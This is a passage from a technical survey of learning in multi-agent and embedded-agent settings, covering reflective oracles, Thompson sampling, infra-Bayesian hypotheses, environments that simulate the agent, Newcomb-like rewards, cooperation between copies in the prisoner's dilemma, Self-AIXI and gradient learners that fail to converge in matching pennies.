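Players who don't know each other's programs rely on forecasts that average over the whole class. A player will randomise only if its forecast gives both choices exactly equal value, and Foster and Young argued that this would almost never happen. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle can make the values equal, because the average includes programs that may never finish and the oracle determines how their missing probability is assigned.

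Suppose the programs that finish contribute 0.48 to the forecast of heads and 0.42 to the forecast of tails, leaving 0.10 unassigned. The oracle can then set the forecast of heads anywhere from 0.48 to 0.58. That range includes the forecasts that make a player indifferent, which are 1/2 when all the stakes are equal and nearby values when the stakes differ slightly.

They also reply that Foster and Young draw the payoffs from a continuous range, which a countable class cannot cover. But almost every number in a continuous range is incomputable, so the new convergence theorem does not apply to the payoffs for which Foster and Young proved that learning fails.

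### When the players don't know the game

Bayesian players can fail if they have to learn the rules of the game as well as the other players' strategies, because they may believe that trying something new would be disastrous.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies between two players who see only their rewards and do not know what game they are in, or even that there is another player. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect zero reward forever if it departs from its current sequence.

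| | Player 1 (wins if the coins match) | Player 2 (wins if they differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | heads, heads, tails, repeated | always heads |
| Wins | 2/3 of rounds | 1/3 of rounds |
| Best reply to the other | always heads | tails, tails, heads, repeated |
| Would win with the best reply | every round | every round |
| Weight on disaster that is enough to deter a patient player | above 1/3 | above 2/3 |

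The last row compares what a player earns now with the most it could expect to earn by changing. Player 2 wins a third of the rounds. If it thinks disaster has a probability of 0.7, it can expect at most 0.3 per round from changing, so it does not change. Neither player ever collects the evidence that would correct the disaster hypothesis, so neither comes close to playing a best response.

In a known repeated game this cannot happen, because the players know that each round's payoffs depend only on that round's actions. In an unknown game, a player may be right to fear a permanent loss, and a Bayesian player has no general reason to risk it.

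#### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues get convergence by changing how the players decide. The method, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, starts from the same weights on the same hypotheses. But instead of averaging over all of them, the player picks one at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and acts as if it were true. After a while the player updates the weights and picks again.

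The player has to stay with each hypothesis long enough for a plan to work. How long it has to stay depends on how fast it discounts future rewards. With γ = 0.95, the weight on the remaining future halves in 14 steps and falls to a tenth in 45. Leike and colleagues' sampler lowers the weight it treats as negligible over time, so it plans further and further ahead.

Suppose player 2 gives the disaster hypothesis a weight of 0.9 and the true account of player 1 a weight of 0.1. A Bayesian would never change, but a Thompson sampler has a one in ten chance of picking the true account at each draw. When it does, it plays tails, tails, heads and wins. This is impossible under the disaster hypothesis, so that hypothesis's weight drops to zero. The chance of this happening within ten draws is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

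But if the disaster had been real, the sampler would have run into it with the same probability. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero on average. Both are measured from the sampler's current position, however. A sampler that has lost all future reward is still doing as well as any strategy could from there, so the loss does not violate the guarantee.

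The second convergence result is that if all players use Thompson sampling over the environments computable with the oracle, then for any computable game and any ε above zero, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. The players need not know the rules or how many other players there are. The game can be a single endless interaction in which early moves have lasting effects, not only a series of repeated rounds.

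In other ways this result is weaker than the one for known games. It shows that departures from equilibrium become improbable, but not that they stop after some round. The players also learn nothing about situations that never arise, so they might respond badly to a move that nobody has tried. The prior weights must add up to exactly 1, because otherwise a player would sometimes fail to draw any hypothesis. Wyeth and colleagues could not extend the proof to weights that a program can only approximate from below, which include the usual simplicity prior.

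### One oracle for everyone

Both results assume that all players consult the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and the choice among them can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

In one simple game, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same side of a coin and nothing otherwise. Each player's program queries the oracle about whether the other player is more likely to play heads than tails, then plays the side the oracle reports as more likely. The conditions on the oracle allow three outcomes: both play heads, both play tails, or both toss fair coins. A particular oracle fixes one of these outcomes before the players meet, so in this game they coordinate without having to learn or negotiate.

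If the players used different oracles, player 1's oracle could have heads built in and player 2's could have tails, and they would choose different sides. They might learn from the mismatch, but the theorems would not guarantee it, because a strategy that uses one oracle may be outside the class defined by another. The classes can differ a great deal because the cut-off for a program that never finishes can be any number, so every probability law is computable with some reflective oracle. All the classes include the ordinary computable strategies, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether they all share anything else.

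Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for real-world players. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption seems to me to limit what the proof explains more than it weakens the proof, because the players learn how the others behave, but the shared oracle already coordinates their reasoning.

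Limit-computability does not make the oracle practical either, because it gives no bound on how long the search takes to settle. Real players would have to stop the search early, and their unfinished tables might disagree, which would bring back the problem of different oracles. Still, these players are easier to approximate than AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that AIXI is not limit-computable, although versions that only need to be nearly optimal are.

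More recent work still assumes that the truth lies in the class. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an agent called AIQI that does not model its environment. It predicts the total discounted reward that would follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. If the best conceivable value is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the theorem guarantees that AIQI will end up within 0.1 of the optimum only if it acts randomly in at most one step in a thousand.

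AIQI's hypotheses must include the true law of its own future rewards. That law depends on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the grain of truth problem arises even with only one agent. The paper again solves it with a reflective oracle. If several AIQI agents each have the true law of their own rewards among their hypotheses, their play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

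### Hypotheses that leave something open

Another approach drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the other agent completely. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed incomplete models, which rule out some possibilities and assign no probabilities among the rest. An example is the hypothesis that an opponent in matching pennies always plays heads in odd-numbered rounds, with no claim about even-numbered ones. Mathematically, an incomplete model is a set of probability laws rather than the single law of an ordinary hypothesis. The true law need only belong to one of these sets, so an agent can learn something about an opponent that is too complex for it to simulate.

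The agent then needs a way to choose without probabilities for everything. In Kosoy's early version, the agent minimises regret, the difference between what it earns and what it could have earned if it had known the true law. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.4 and another pays an unknown amount between 0 and 1. An agent that considers only the worst case always takes the 0.4. To minimise its maximum regret, the agent should instead try the unknown machine with probability 0.6, which keeps its expected regret to at most 0.24 whatever that machine pays.

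Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed, returns to the worst case but applies it within each hypothesis separately. For hypotheses Φ₁, Φ₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …, a policy π has the score

Σ wᵢ · ( min over μ in Φᵢ of V(π, μ) )

If every hypothesis contains just one law, this is the ordinary Bayesian average. An agent can therefore still explore when its more specific hypotheses make exploring worthwhile, and it does not have to treat every imaginable disaster as certain.

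In matching pennies, an agent that relies on the hypothesis about odd-numbered rounds can play heads in those rounds and toss a fair coin in the others. It wins three quarters of the time on average, however the opponent plays in the even-numbered rounds. With no constraint on the opponent, the agent can toss a fair coin every round and win half of them on average, even against a second AIXI. Neither guarantee requires a shared oracle or a prediction of what the opponent will do in rounds the hypothesis doesn't cover.

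Such guarantees are weaker in games where both players can gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, an agent that allows for any behaviour by the other player can secure a total of only 10, by always defecting, although mutual cooperation yields 30. The agent does better with the hypothesis that the other player will cooperate for as long as it does, because cooperating then yields 30 and defecting at once yields only 14. It needs a hypothesis that captures the other player's willingness to cooperate, but it does not need to know how that player reasons.

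## What if the environment responds to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions?

In AIXI and universal intelligence, an environment responds only to what the agent does, because its law μ(e | h, a) does not include the agent's policy π. This remains true when players share a reflective oracle, because they still respond only to histories.

The assumption that the environment responds only to the agent's actions fails if someone can inspect the agent. A buyer might run a copy of a negotiating program through test cases before dealing with the original, and then respond to offers that the original never makes. The assumption can also mislead an agent that deals with a copy of itself. Neither copy reads the other's program, but they tend to make the same choice, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

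### Environments that can simulate the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) give the environment the agent's program as an extra input, so the next percept is a function μ(π, h) of both the agent π and the history h. Such an "extended environment" can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that never happened, and base the percept on what the copy does. They compare it to an obstacle course where spikes appear if the player would have stepped on a button had there been one.

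The "Tempting Button" environment is a series of rooms, each with a 25% chance of containing a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history, but with a button in the current room. If the copy pushes the button, the agent gets −1, and otherwise it gets +1.

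Pushing a real button earns the agent reward, and the push itself never lowers its reward, then or later. But an agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, while an agent that never pushes averages +0.5. An agent that would push with probability x averages 0.5 − x. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test five times.

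| Algorithm | Average reward per room | Value of x that gives this average |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.95 |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.97 |
| A2C | −0.498 | 1.00 |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.74 |

An agent that tossed a coin in every room would have averaged 0, so all four did worse than chance. These algorithms credit a reward to the actions that came before it. Pushing a button always brings +1, and in the empty rooms no action does better than any other, so the algorithms learn to push.

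Alexander and colleagues argue that doing well across many extended environments requires self-reflection. If a game's rules depend on what is in a box, and players may look inside without penalty, those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment, the rules depend on the agent's own program, so an agent that examines itself has a similar advantage. Alexander and colleagues score self-reflection by extending Legg and Hutter's sum to all computable extended environments whose total reward lies between −1 and 1.

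Tempting Button alone does not show that an agent needs to examine its own program, because the agent's habits also show up in its history. If the agent stopped pressing buttons for a while, empty rooms would start to give a reward of +1, and a learner that searches its whole history for patterns could notice the change.

Alexander and colleagues describe an extended environment that first checks what the agent would do immediately after an action it never actually takes. Two agents that behave identically in every situation they can reach can still receive different rewards in this environment, because they would act differently in a situation they can't reach. Two such agents always get the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but their extended scores can differ. To do well in environments like this, an agent's program has to choose the right action even in situations where the agent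 would already have broken its own rules.

#### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also tested a simple form of self-examination, which they call a reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action in its history. If so, it acts as it did before the modification; otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. A deterministic agent always passes the check on its real history, so the modification makes no difference in an ordinary environment. It affects only simulated copies, which may be given histories that the agent would never have produced.

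The test used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Each action included an extra choice that had no effect on the pole. In one version, the agent lost reward unless its extra choice matched the one it would have made if all its past rewards had been zero. In the other, the choice had to match that of a copy with half the agent's learning rate. Two algorithms, DQN and PPO, each played 10,000 episodes with the reality check and 10,000 without it, in ten repetitions. The check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions.

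The improvement occurs because a copy that has never received a reward soon finds actions in its history that it would not have taken, so it freezes. The environment then rewards the agent for repeating one choice, which is easy to learn. The experiment shows that an agent's behaviour in imaginary situations can affect its real rewards. It is weaker evidence that the agent has learned something about itself, because the check works by making the copy's behaviour trivial. An environment could also punish agents for freezing, so whether the check raises the overall score depends on the reference machine that sets the weights.

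### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues studied a narrower class of environments in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Alexander and colleagues explain that these environments can respond to what the agent would do in situations that differ from the real one only in the latest observation. In a model with states, the reward R(s, a, π) depends on the state, the action and the whole policy, whereas the reward function in a Markov decision process does not depend on the policy.

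The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take a closed box, or the closed box together with an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running the player's policy once, and the policy takes only the closed box with probability q. The closed box is then full with probability q, and the expected rewards are:

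R(closed box only, q) = 1,000,000q

R(both boxes, q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

A policy that mixes the two in these proportions earns 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) dollars on average. The average is highest when q is 1, so the best policy always takes only the closed box and earns $1 million.

A value-based learner, such as a Q-learning agent, cannot stay at that policy. It estimates the reward that follows each action and favours the action with the higher estimate. Whatever q is, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so a learner that occasionally takes both will learn this and start to do so more often. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty more often, but the $1,000 difference remains. The learner ends up with q close to 0 and earns about $1,000 each time.

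A value-based learner that keeps trying every action can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given the rewards that the policy itself brings about. If another action were better under those rewards, the learner would eventually estimate its value as higher and change its policy. Decision theorists call a policy that meets this condition ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

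Sometimes the learner cannot settle even on a ratifiable policy. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies runs the agent's policy once and plays the opposite side. If the agent plays heads with probability q, heads wins with probability 1 − q and tails wins with probability q. Only q = 1/2 is ratifiable. But a learner that nearly always plays whichever side it estimates is more likely to win is never close to 1/2, so its policy keeps switching.

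In Newcomb's problem, the learner's estimates are correct once its policy settles. Taking only the closed box would earn it almost nothing as long as its policy stayed the same. For any one policy, the rewards follow a fixed law that the learner can discover. Its mistake is to assume that the same law would hold if it adopted a different policy.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues address this problem by using universes, rather than environments, as the agent's hypotheses. An environment gives probabilities only for percepts, while a universe λ also gives a probability λ(a | h) for the agent's own next action. The agent is uncertain about what it will do, and it learns about itself in the same way as it learns about everything else.

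An embedded Bayesian agent holds a mixture ρ of universes and updates the weights after its own actions as well as after percepts:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

It then uses the new weights to forecast the percept:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

AIXI would use the old weights w(λ | h) in the second formula, because the candidate environments in its mixture don't specify which action it will choose. For an embedded agent, its own action is evidence about which universe it is in, so taking the action can change its forecast even when the action doesn't affect the outcome.

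The agent plans with ρ(e | h, a) much as AIXI plans with ξ(e | h, a). In effect, it chooses the action that, once taken, would lead it to expect the most reward, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. The mixture must give every possible history a positive probability, because otherwise the second formula would divide by zero for some actions and leave their forecasts undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty.

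Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent if its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent. It behaves differently only if its prior links the two. Such links are common, since organisms share genes, several AI systems can run on the same base model, and unrelated agents may arrive at similar solutions to the same problem.

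### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a player that resembles it, with the same payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). The agent thinks that the other player will act as it does with probability p, whichever action it takes. The conditional expectations are:

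E(reward | cooperate) = 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

E(reward | defect) = 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7 (about 0.71). At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At p = 0.5, the agent's action does not help predict the other player's, and defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 1.5.

Under causal decision theory, this calculation is wrong because an agent should count only what its action causes, and its action does not cause the other player's. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates. The agent's choice cannot affect c, so cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c. Defecting is better by 1 + c for every value of c. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore defects even against an exact copy of itself.

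Evidential theorists can point out that two copies that reason causally receive 1 each, while two that reason evidentially receive 3 each. Causal theorists can answer that the cooperators were lucky to face another cooperator, and that either would have received 5 by defecting. The disagreement is about that last claim. If the players are exact, deterministic copies with the same information, they cannot act differently, so neither could have received 5. Near-copies sometimes act differently, so one can receive 5, which makes the causal answer harder to dismiss.

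Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theorists. They argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts to treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. They also chose this approach because it allows such agents to cooperate, and because it suits how current AI models are trained. These models learn to estimate conditional probabilities like ρ(e | h, a), which do not easily separate causes from evidence.

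#### Learning that the other player is a copy

The agent does not have to know p in advance. Suppose two exact copies play repeated rounds, and each cares only about the current round's reward, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each starts with a weight of 0.1 on the hypothesis that the other is a copy and 0.9 on the hypothesis that the other is an unrelated player, equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round. If c is now the weight on the copy hypothesis, then p = c + (1 − c)/2.

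| Round | Weight on a copy | p | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.80 | defect |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 2.64 | defect |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1.96 | 2.38 | defect |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.06 | cooperate |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 2.46 | 1.72 | cooperate |

Because they are copies, the players always make the same choice, and each round of matching choices doubles the odds on the copy hypothesis. In round 4, p passes 5/7, and both players cooperate from then on.

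But mutual defection can be weak evidence of similarity, because an unrelated player that always defects would produce the same record. Suppose a fifth of the weight the agent puts on unrelated players goes to players that always defect. Matching defections then eventually stop adding evidence of similarity, and the agent never cooperates unless its initial weight on a copy is above 1/11. Meulemans and colleagues derive a similar threshold for slightly different payoffs. Two copies learn to cooperate above the threshold and defect forever below it. In both cases they come to predict each other correctly.

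### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could do better by defecting while the other's strategy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore describe where their agents end up as a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, with the player's own action counted as evidence, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. In the ε version, the probabilities may be wrong by up to ε.

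Their main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. The players' beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, which here means they give positive weight to the true universe, including each player's own strategy. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. The reasoning is similar to Kalai and Lehrer's.

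A player's beliefs still have to cover actions it never takes. Suppose a player gives probability 1 − δ to both players cooperating and δ to both defecting, where δ is tiny. If it defected, it would conclude that the other player was defecting too, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it instead gave probability δ to defecting while the other player cooperates, it would expect 5 from defecting. Both beliefs make mutual cooperation almost certain, but cooperating is rational only under the first. A player with the first belief never defects, so it never finds out whether it was right about what would happen if it did.

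An embedded equilibrium is stricter than a subjective embedded equilibrium because all players must use the same account of what a departure would imply about the others. This account could reflect known facts, such as that the players are close relatives or that a designer has made them copies. If everyone agrees that the others' strategies would stay the same, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. If everyone agrees that the players are copies, mutual cooperation is also an embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that play converges towards an embedded equilibrium if all the players start with the same mixture of universes. Without that condition, the players may reach a subjective embedded equilibrium that matches no embedded equilibrium.

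The theory predicts much less when the players have to learn their payoffs or cannot see everything the others do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, since a player may, for instance, be convinced that any change would bring disaster. The players still converge to an equilibrium of this kind, but that rules out almost nothing about how they will behave.

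In this broader setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate with a copy. Its environments can make the next percept depend on its latest action, so one of its hypotheses can be that the other player copies whatever it does. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with enough weight on this hypothesis ends up cooperating, just as an embedded agent does. Its forecasts are correct, although it wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. The model of agent and environment can therefore produce cooperation between copies without beliefs about universes. The embedded version adds a true explanation of why the two actions match.

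### Are universes with similar agents simpler?

Whether two copies of an agent cooperate depends on how much weight they initially give to the possibility that they are similar. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours similarity. A universe with two different agents of 400 bits each takes about 800 bits to describe, plus whatever the rest of the universe needs. If the agents are identical, the description needs only one program and an instruction to use it twice. This saves nearly 400 bits, so the universe with identical agents gets vastly more prior weight.

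That comparison is with one particular unrelated partner, but to decide what to do, the agent has to compare a copy with all the possible unrelated partners together. Their combined weight is not small, because some of them, such as a player that always defects, take only a few bits to describe. If the instruction to use the same program twice takes 5 bits, the odds on a copy start at around 1 to 32, or somewhat better. The odds improve as the other player does complicated things that the agent would also have done and that simple programs would not. The simplicity of the copy hypothesis makes it easy for an agent to discover that it is playing a copy, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will cooperate in the first round.

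Meulemans and colleagues also prove a more general result. Under a simplicity prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other, whichever reference machine defines simplicity. They measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν by comparing the prior weight of the pair with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

S = log₂ ( w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) )

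Suppose the agent and its partner are each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and have a 90% chance of being the same type. A pair of cooperators then has a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.25 if their types were independent, so S is about 0.85 bits. For a cooperator and a defector, S is about −2.3 bits. The average over all four pairs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.53 bits. When this average is positive, the agent can use what it knows about itself to help predict a partner it has never met. Meulemans and colleagues show that the linked prior's forecasts are on average at least as good as those of a prior that ignores the link, if universes occur as often as the linked prior implies.

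The theorem guarantees only that the average is above zero, not that the link is strong enough to take p above 5/7. The formula also does not measure resemblance specifically, because a prior that paired each agent with its opposite would score just as highly.

### How Self-AIXI gets a grain of truth about itself

An agent that predicts its own actions can also use those predictions to plan. Catt and colleagues introduced an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans by searching through every possible course of action up to its horizon. Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures, one over environments (ξ) and one over policies it might itself be following (ζ). For each action, it calculates the reward it would expect if it took that action now and then behaved as ζ predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest value.

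Each choice looks only one step beyond the agent's habits, but those habits improve. At first ζ may predict poor behaviour, and each choice is a small improvement on it. As ζ learns to predict these improvements, the next choice improves on behaviour that is already better. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as one-step planning that turns into two-step, then three-step planning, and so on.

For this to work, ζ has to learn to predict Self-AIXI, so the class of policies must contain Self-AIXI's own policy. This is the grain of truth problem again, within a single agent. Catt and colleagues did not show that any class met this condition. The reflective oracle that lets players include each other among their hypotheses also solves this problem. With the oracle, a program can carry out Self-AIXI's calculations, so Self-AIXI's policy is one of the policies in ζ. Meulemans and colleagues and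 Wyeth and colleagues found this solution independently, and Meulemans and colleagues also extend it to embedded agents and whole universes.

Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative called a reflective universal inductor. Programs can query it for the probability of the next bit of a history under a mixture of all such programs, including themselves. When a program never finishes, a reflective oracle assigns its missing probability arbitrarily, but the inductor leaves it out of the forecast, as Solomonoff's predictor does. However, every agent must use the same prior and can make only a limited number of queries before each action, so it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though that number can grow over time.

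Self-AIXI can fail to act optimally even when its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's behaviour if a further condition holds, and conjectured that it holds for all reasonable classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture using a prior that contains dogmatic beliefs. For some choice of reference machine, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain the truth. Any agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead has the same problem, but agents that plan further and further ahead avoid it.

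Self-AIXI also learns nothing about other agents from its own choices. Its actions change only the weights in ζ, and its percepts change only the weights in ξ. If it played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it could become certain that it was about to cooperate without becoming any more confident that the copy would. An embedded agent uses a single mixture of universes, so evidence about its own choice also changes its beliefs about the copy's choice.

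### Agents that the environment stores and computes

An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about itself, but it still calculates its choices outside the world it describes. In 2012, Orseau and Ring removed this separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They were concerned that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't realise that others could alter its memory or its computer.

A formal model can make the agent part of its environment in two steps. In the first, the environment stores the agent's program and memory and can change both. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually run, which may be different. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still does the computing. In the second step, the environment does the computing too, so the agent can think only as fast as the environment's laws allow.

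Actions and percepts then disappear from the formula. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of a starting program comes from the equation

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · ( γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) )

where the sum runs over everything πₜ could be. Here ρ is an estimate of how the world develops, u scores each history between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ determine how much each step counts. The most intelligent agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among those no longer than a chosen limit. After the first step, the world decides everything else about the agent, including its length.

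Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent begins as a square patch of cells, part of which is its "heart". The score is 1 at each step while the heart keeps its pattern, and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best starting program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. That program may have to learn to detect and avoid gliders. A long calculation takes many steps of the automaton, and a glider may arrive before it finishes.

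A world that contains the agent's program can also treat that agent differently from every other. Orseau and Ring point out that, for any agent, some environment gives it no reward and gives every other agent full reward at every step. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, even in the long run. These environments can recognise the agent's program itself, whereas the adversarial environments on Legg and Hutter's list can respond only to how an agent acts.

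#### What the embedded models leave out

The two embedded models each remove part of the separation between agent and world that Demski and Garrabrant called "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

| | Embedded Bayesian agent | Space-time embedded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Its hypotheses include its own actions | It is a part of the world's state |
| Size | Needs an oracle that no computer can provide | Has only the time and memory that the world gives it |
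| Damage | Plans as if its program will stay intact | The world can alter or destroy it |
| Learning | Proven to converge if its beliefs contain the truth | No theorem about what it learns |

The embedded Bayesian agent does not have the computational limits of a real machine. Its reflective oracle lets it reason about agents as powerful as itself, but a real agent must be much smaller than the world it reasons about and must choose which questions to spend time on.

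It also does not plan for damage to itself. A universe in its mixture can stop producing actions and percepts, so the agent can represent the end of everything, including itself. But when it computes a best response, it ignores its predictions of its own later behaviour and assumes it will be able to choose every later action. It could foresee that a fall would bring low rewards, but not that the fall would impair its later reasoning. The versions that plan only a few steps ahead use their self-predictions for later behaviour, so they could in principle account for such an injury. The convergence theorems do not show that they would learn to do so before the injury happened.

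Orseau and Ring include both limited computation and damage, but their equation is a standard for choosing a program and gives no method for finding one. They point out that it depends on ρ, an accurate account of the universe, which nobody has. Designers outside the agent choose the starting program and the scoring rule, which the agent need not represent. Whether the winning program learns, predicts itself or recognises other agents depends entirely on whether these abilities help it score well. The boundary of the agent may also disappear once the world begins to run. In the cellular automaton, the heart could drift away from its original cells, and Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the grid would then count as the agent.

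## What happens to learning algorithms when the other agents learn too?

AIXI requires only a fixed law over histories, but most practical reinforcement learning algorithms also assume that the environment is stationary. A second learner violates the stationarity assumption. An algorithm that works reliably alone may then cycle without converging, settle on a result that is bad for everyone, or become easy to exploit.

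### Why convergence proofs assume stationarity

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

The step size α is between 0 and 1. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. On average, the updates pull the table towards one whose largest error is at most γ times the current largest error. With γ = 0.9, a table that is off by at most 10 moves towards one that is off by at most 9. The random part of the rewards averages out as α shrinks.

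Both steps of the proof assume that the same state and action always give the same probabilities of rewards and next states. If those probabilities change, the correct values change too, and the table still averages in the old rewards. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies plays heads for 100 rounds and then tails for good, and the learner cares only about the current round. If the learner weights all rounds equally, its estimate for heads is 1 after 100 wins, and 100 losses are then needed to bring it down to 0. With α constant at 0.1, seven losses are enough. But with a constant α, random results keep moving the estimates, so they would not converge even against an opponent who tossed the same biased coin forever.

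When all the agents learn at once, each one sees the reward for the same action change as the others adapt, partly in response to its own updates. A fixed law over histories may still describe this process, as it did for the counting opponent, but the learner's states, such as the last round's actions, leave out what the other player has learned. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, give this as a reason why standard single-agent algorithms often fail among other learners.

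### Two gradient learners in matching pennies

Many algorithms adjust a policy directly instead of keeping a table. They use gradient ascent, which changes each parameter of the policy in proportion to how steeply the expected reward rises as that parameter increases.

Let player 1, who wants the coins to match, play heads with probability 1/2 + x, and player 2 with probability 1/2 + y. The coins match with probability 1/2 + 2xy, so at a stake of 1, player 1 expects 4xy and player 2 expects −4xy. The slopes are 4y for player 1 and −4x for player 2. If both take a step of size 0.05 at the same time, the new values are

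x′ = x + 0.2y

y′ = y − 0.2x

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.04(x² + y²), so the squared distance from the equilibrium, where both players toss fair coins, grows by 4% at every step.

| Step | Player 1's probability of heads | Player 2's probability of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
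| 50 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Player 1 starts out favouring heads, so player 2 moves towards tails. Player 1 follows, player 2 turns back towards heads, and the swings get wider. At step 86 the update rule would push player 2's probability of heads above 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but even with infinitely small steps the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance instead of approaching it.

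The same rule works well against a player whose strategy is fixed. If player 2 kept playing heads 60% of the time, player 1 would raise its own probability of heads by 0.02 at each step. Starting from 0.5, it would reach the best response, always playing heads, in 25 steps.

### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

In the two formulas, neither player's adjustment depends on its own distance from even play. When player 2 tosses a fair coin, player 1 earns the same whatever it does, so it has no incentive to return to the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) found in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that a similar problem affects a very large class of learning rules.

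"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) defines a learning rule as uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. It proves that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with a single equilibrium. The proof does not assume that players are rational or try to improve their payoffs. The theorem covers rules that run in continuous time, change smoothly, and ignore past play, and it requires small displacements from the equilibrium to die out at an exponential rate for a rule to count as convergent.

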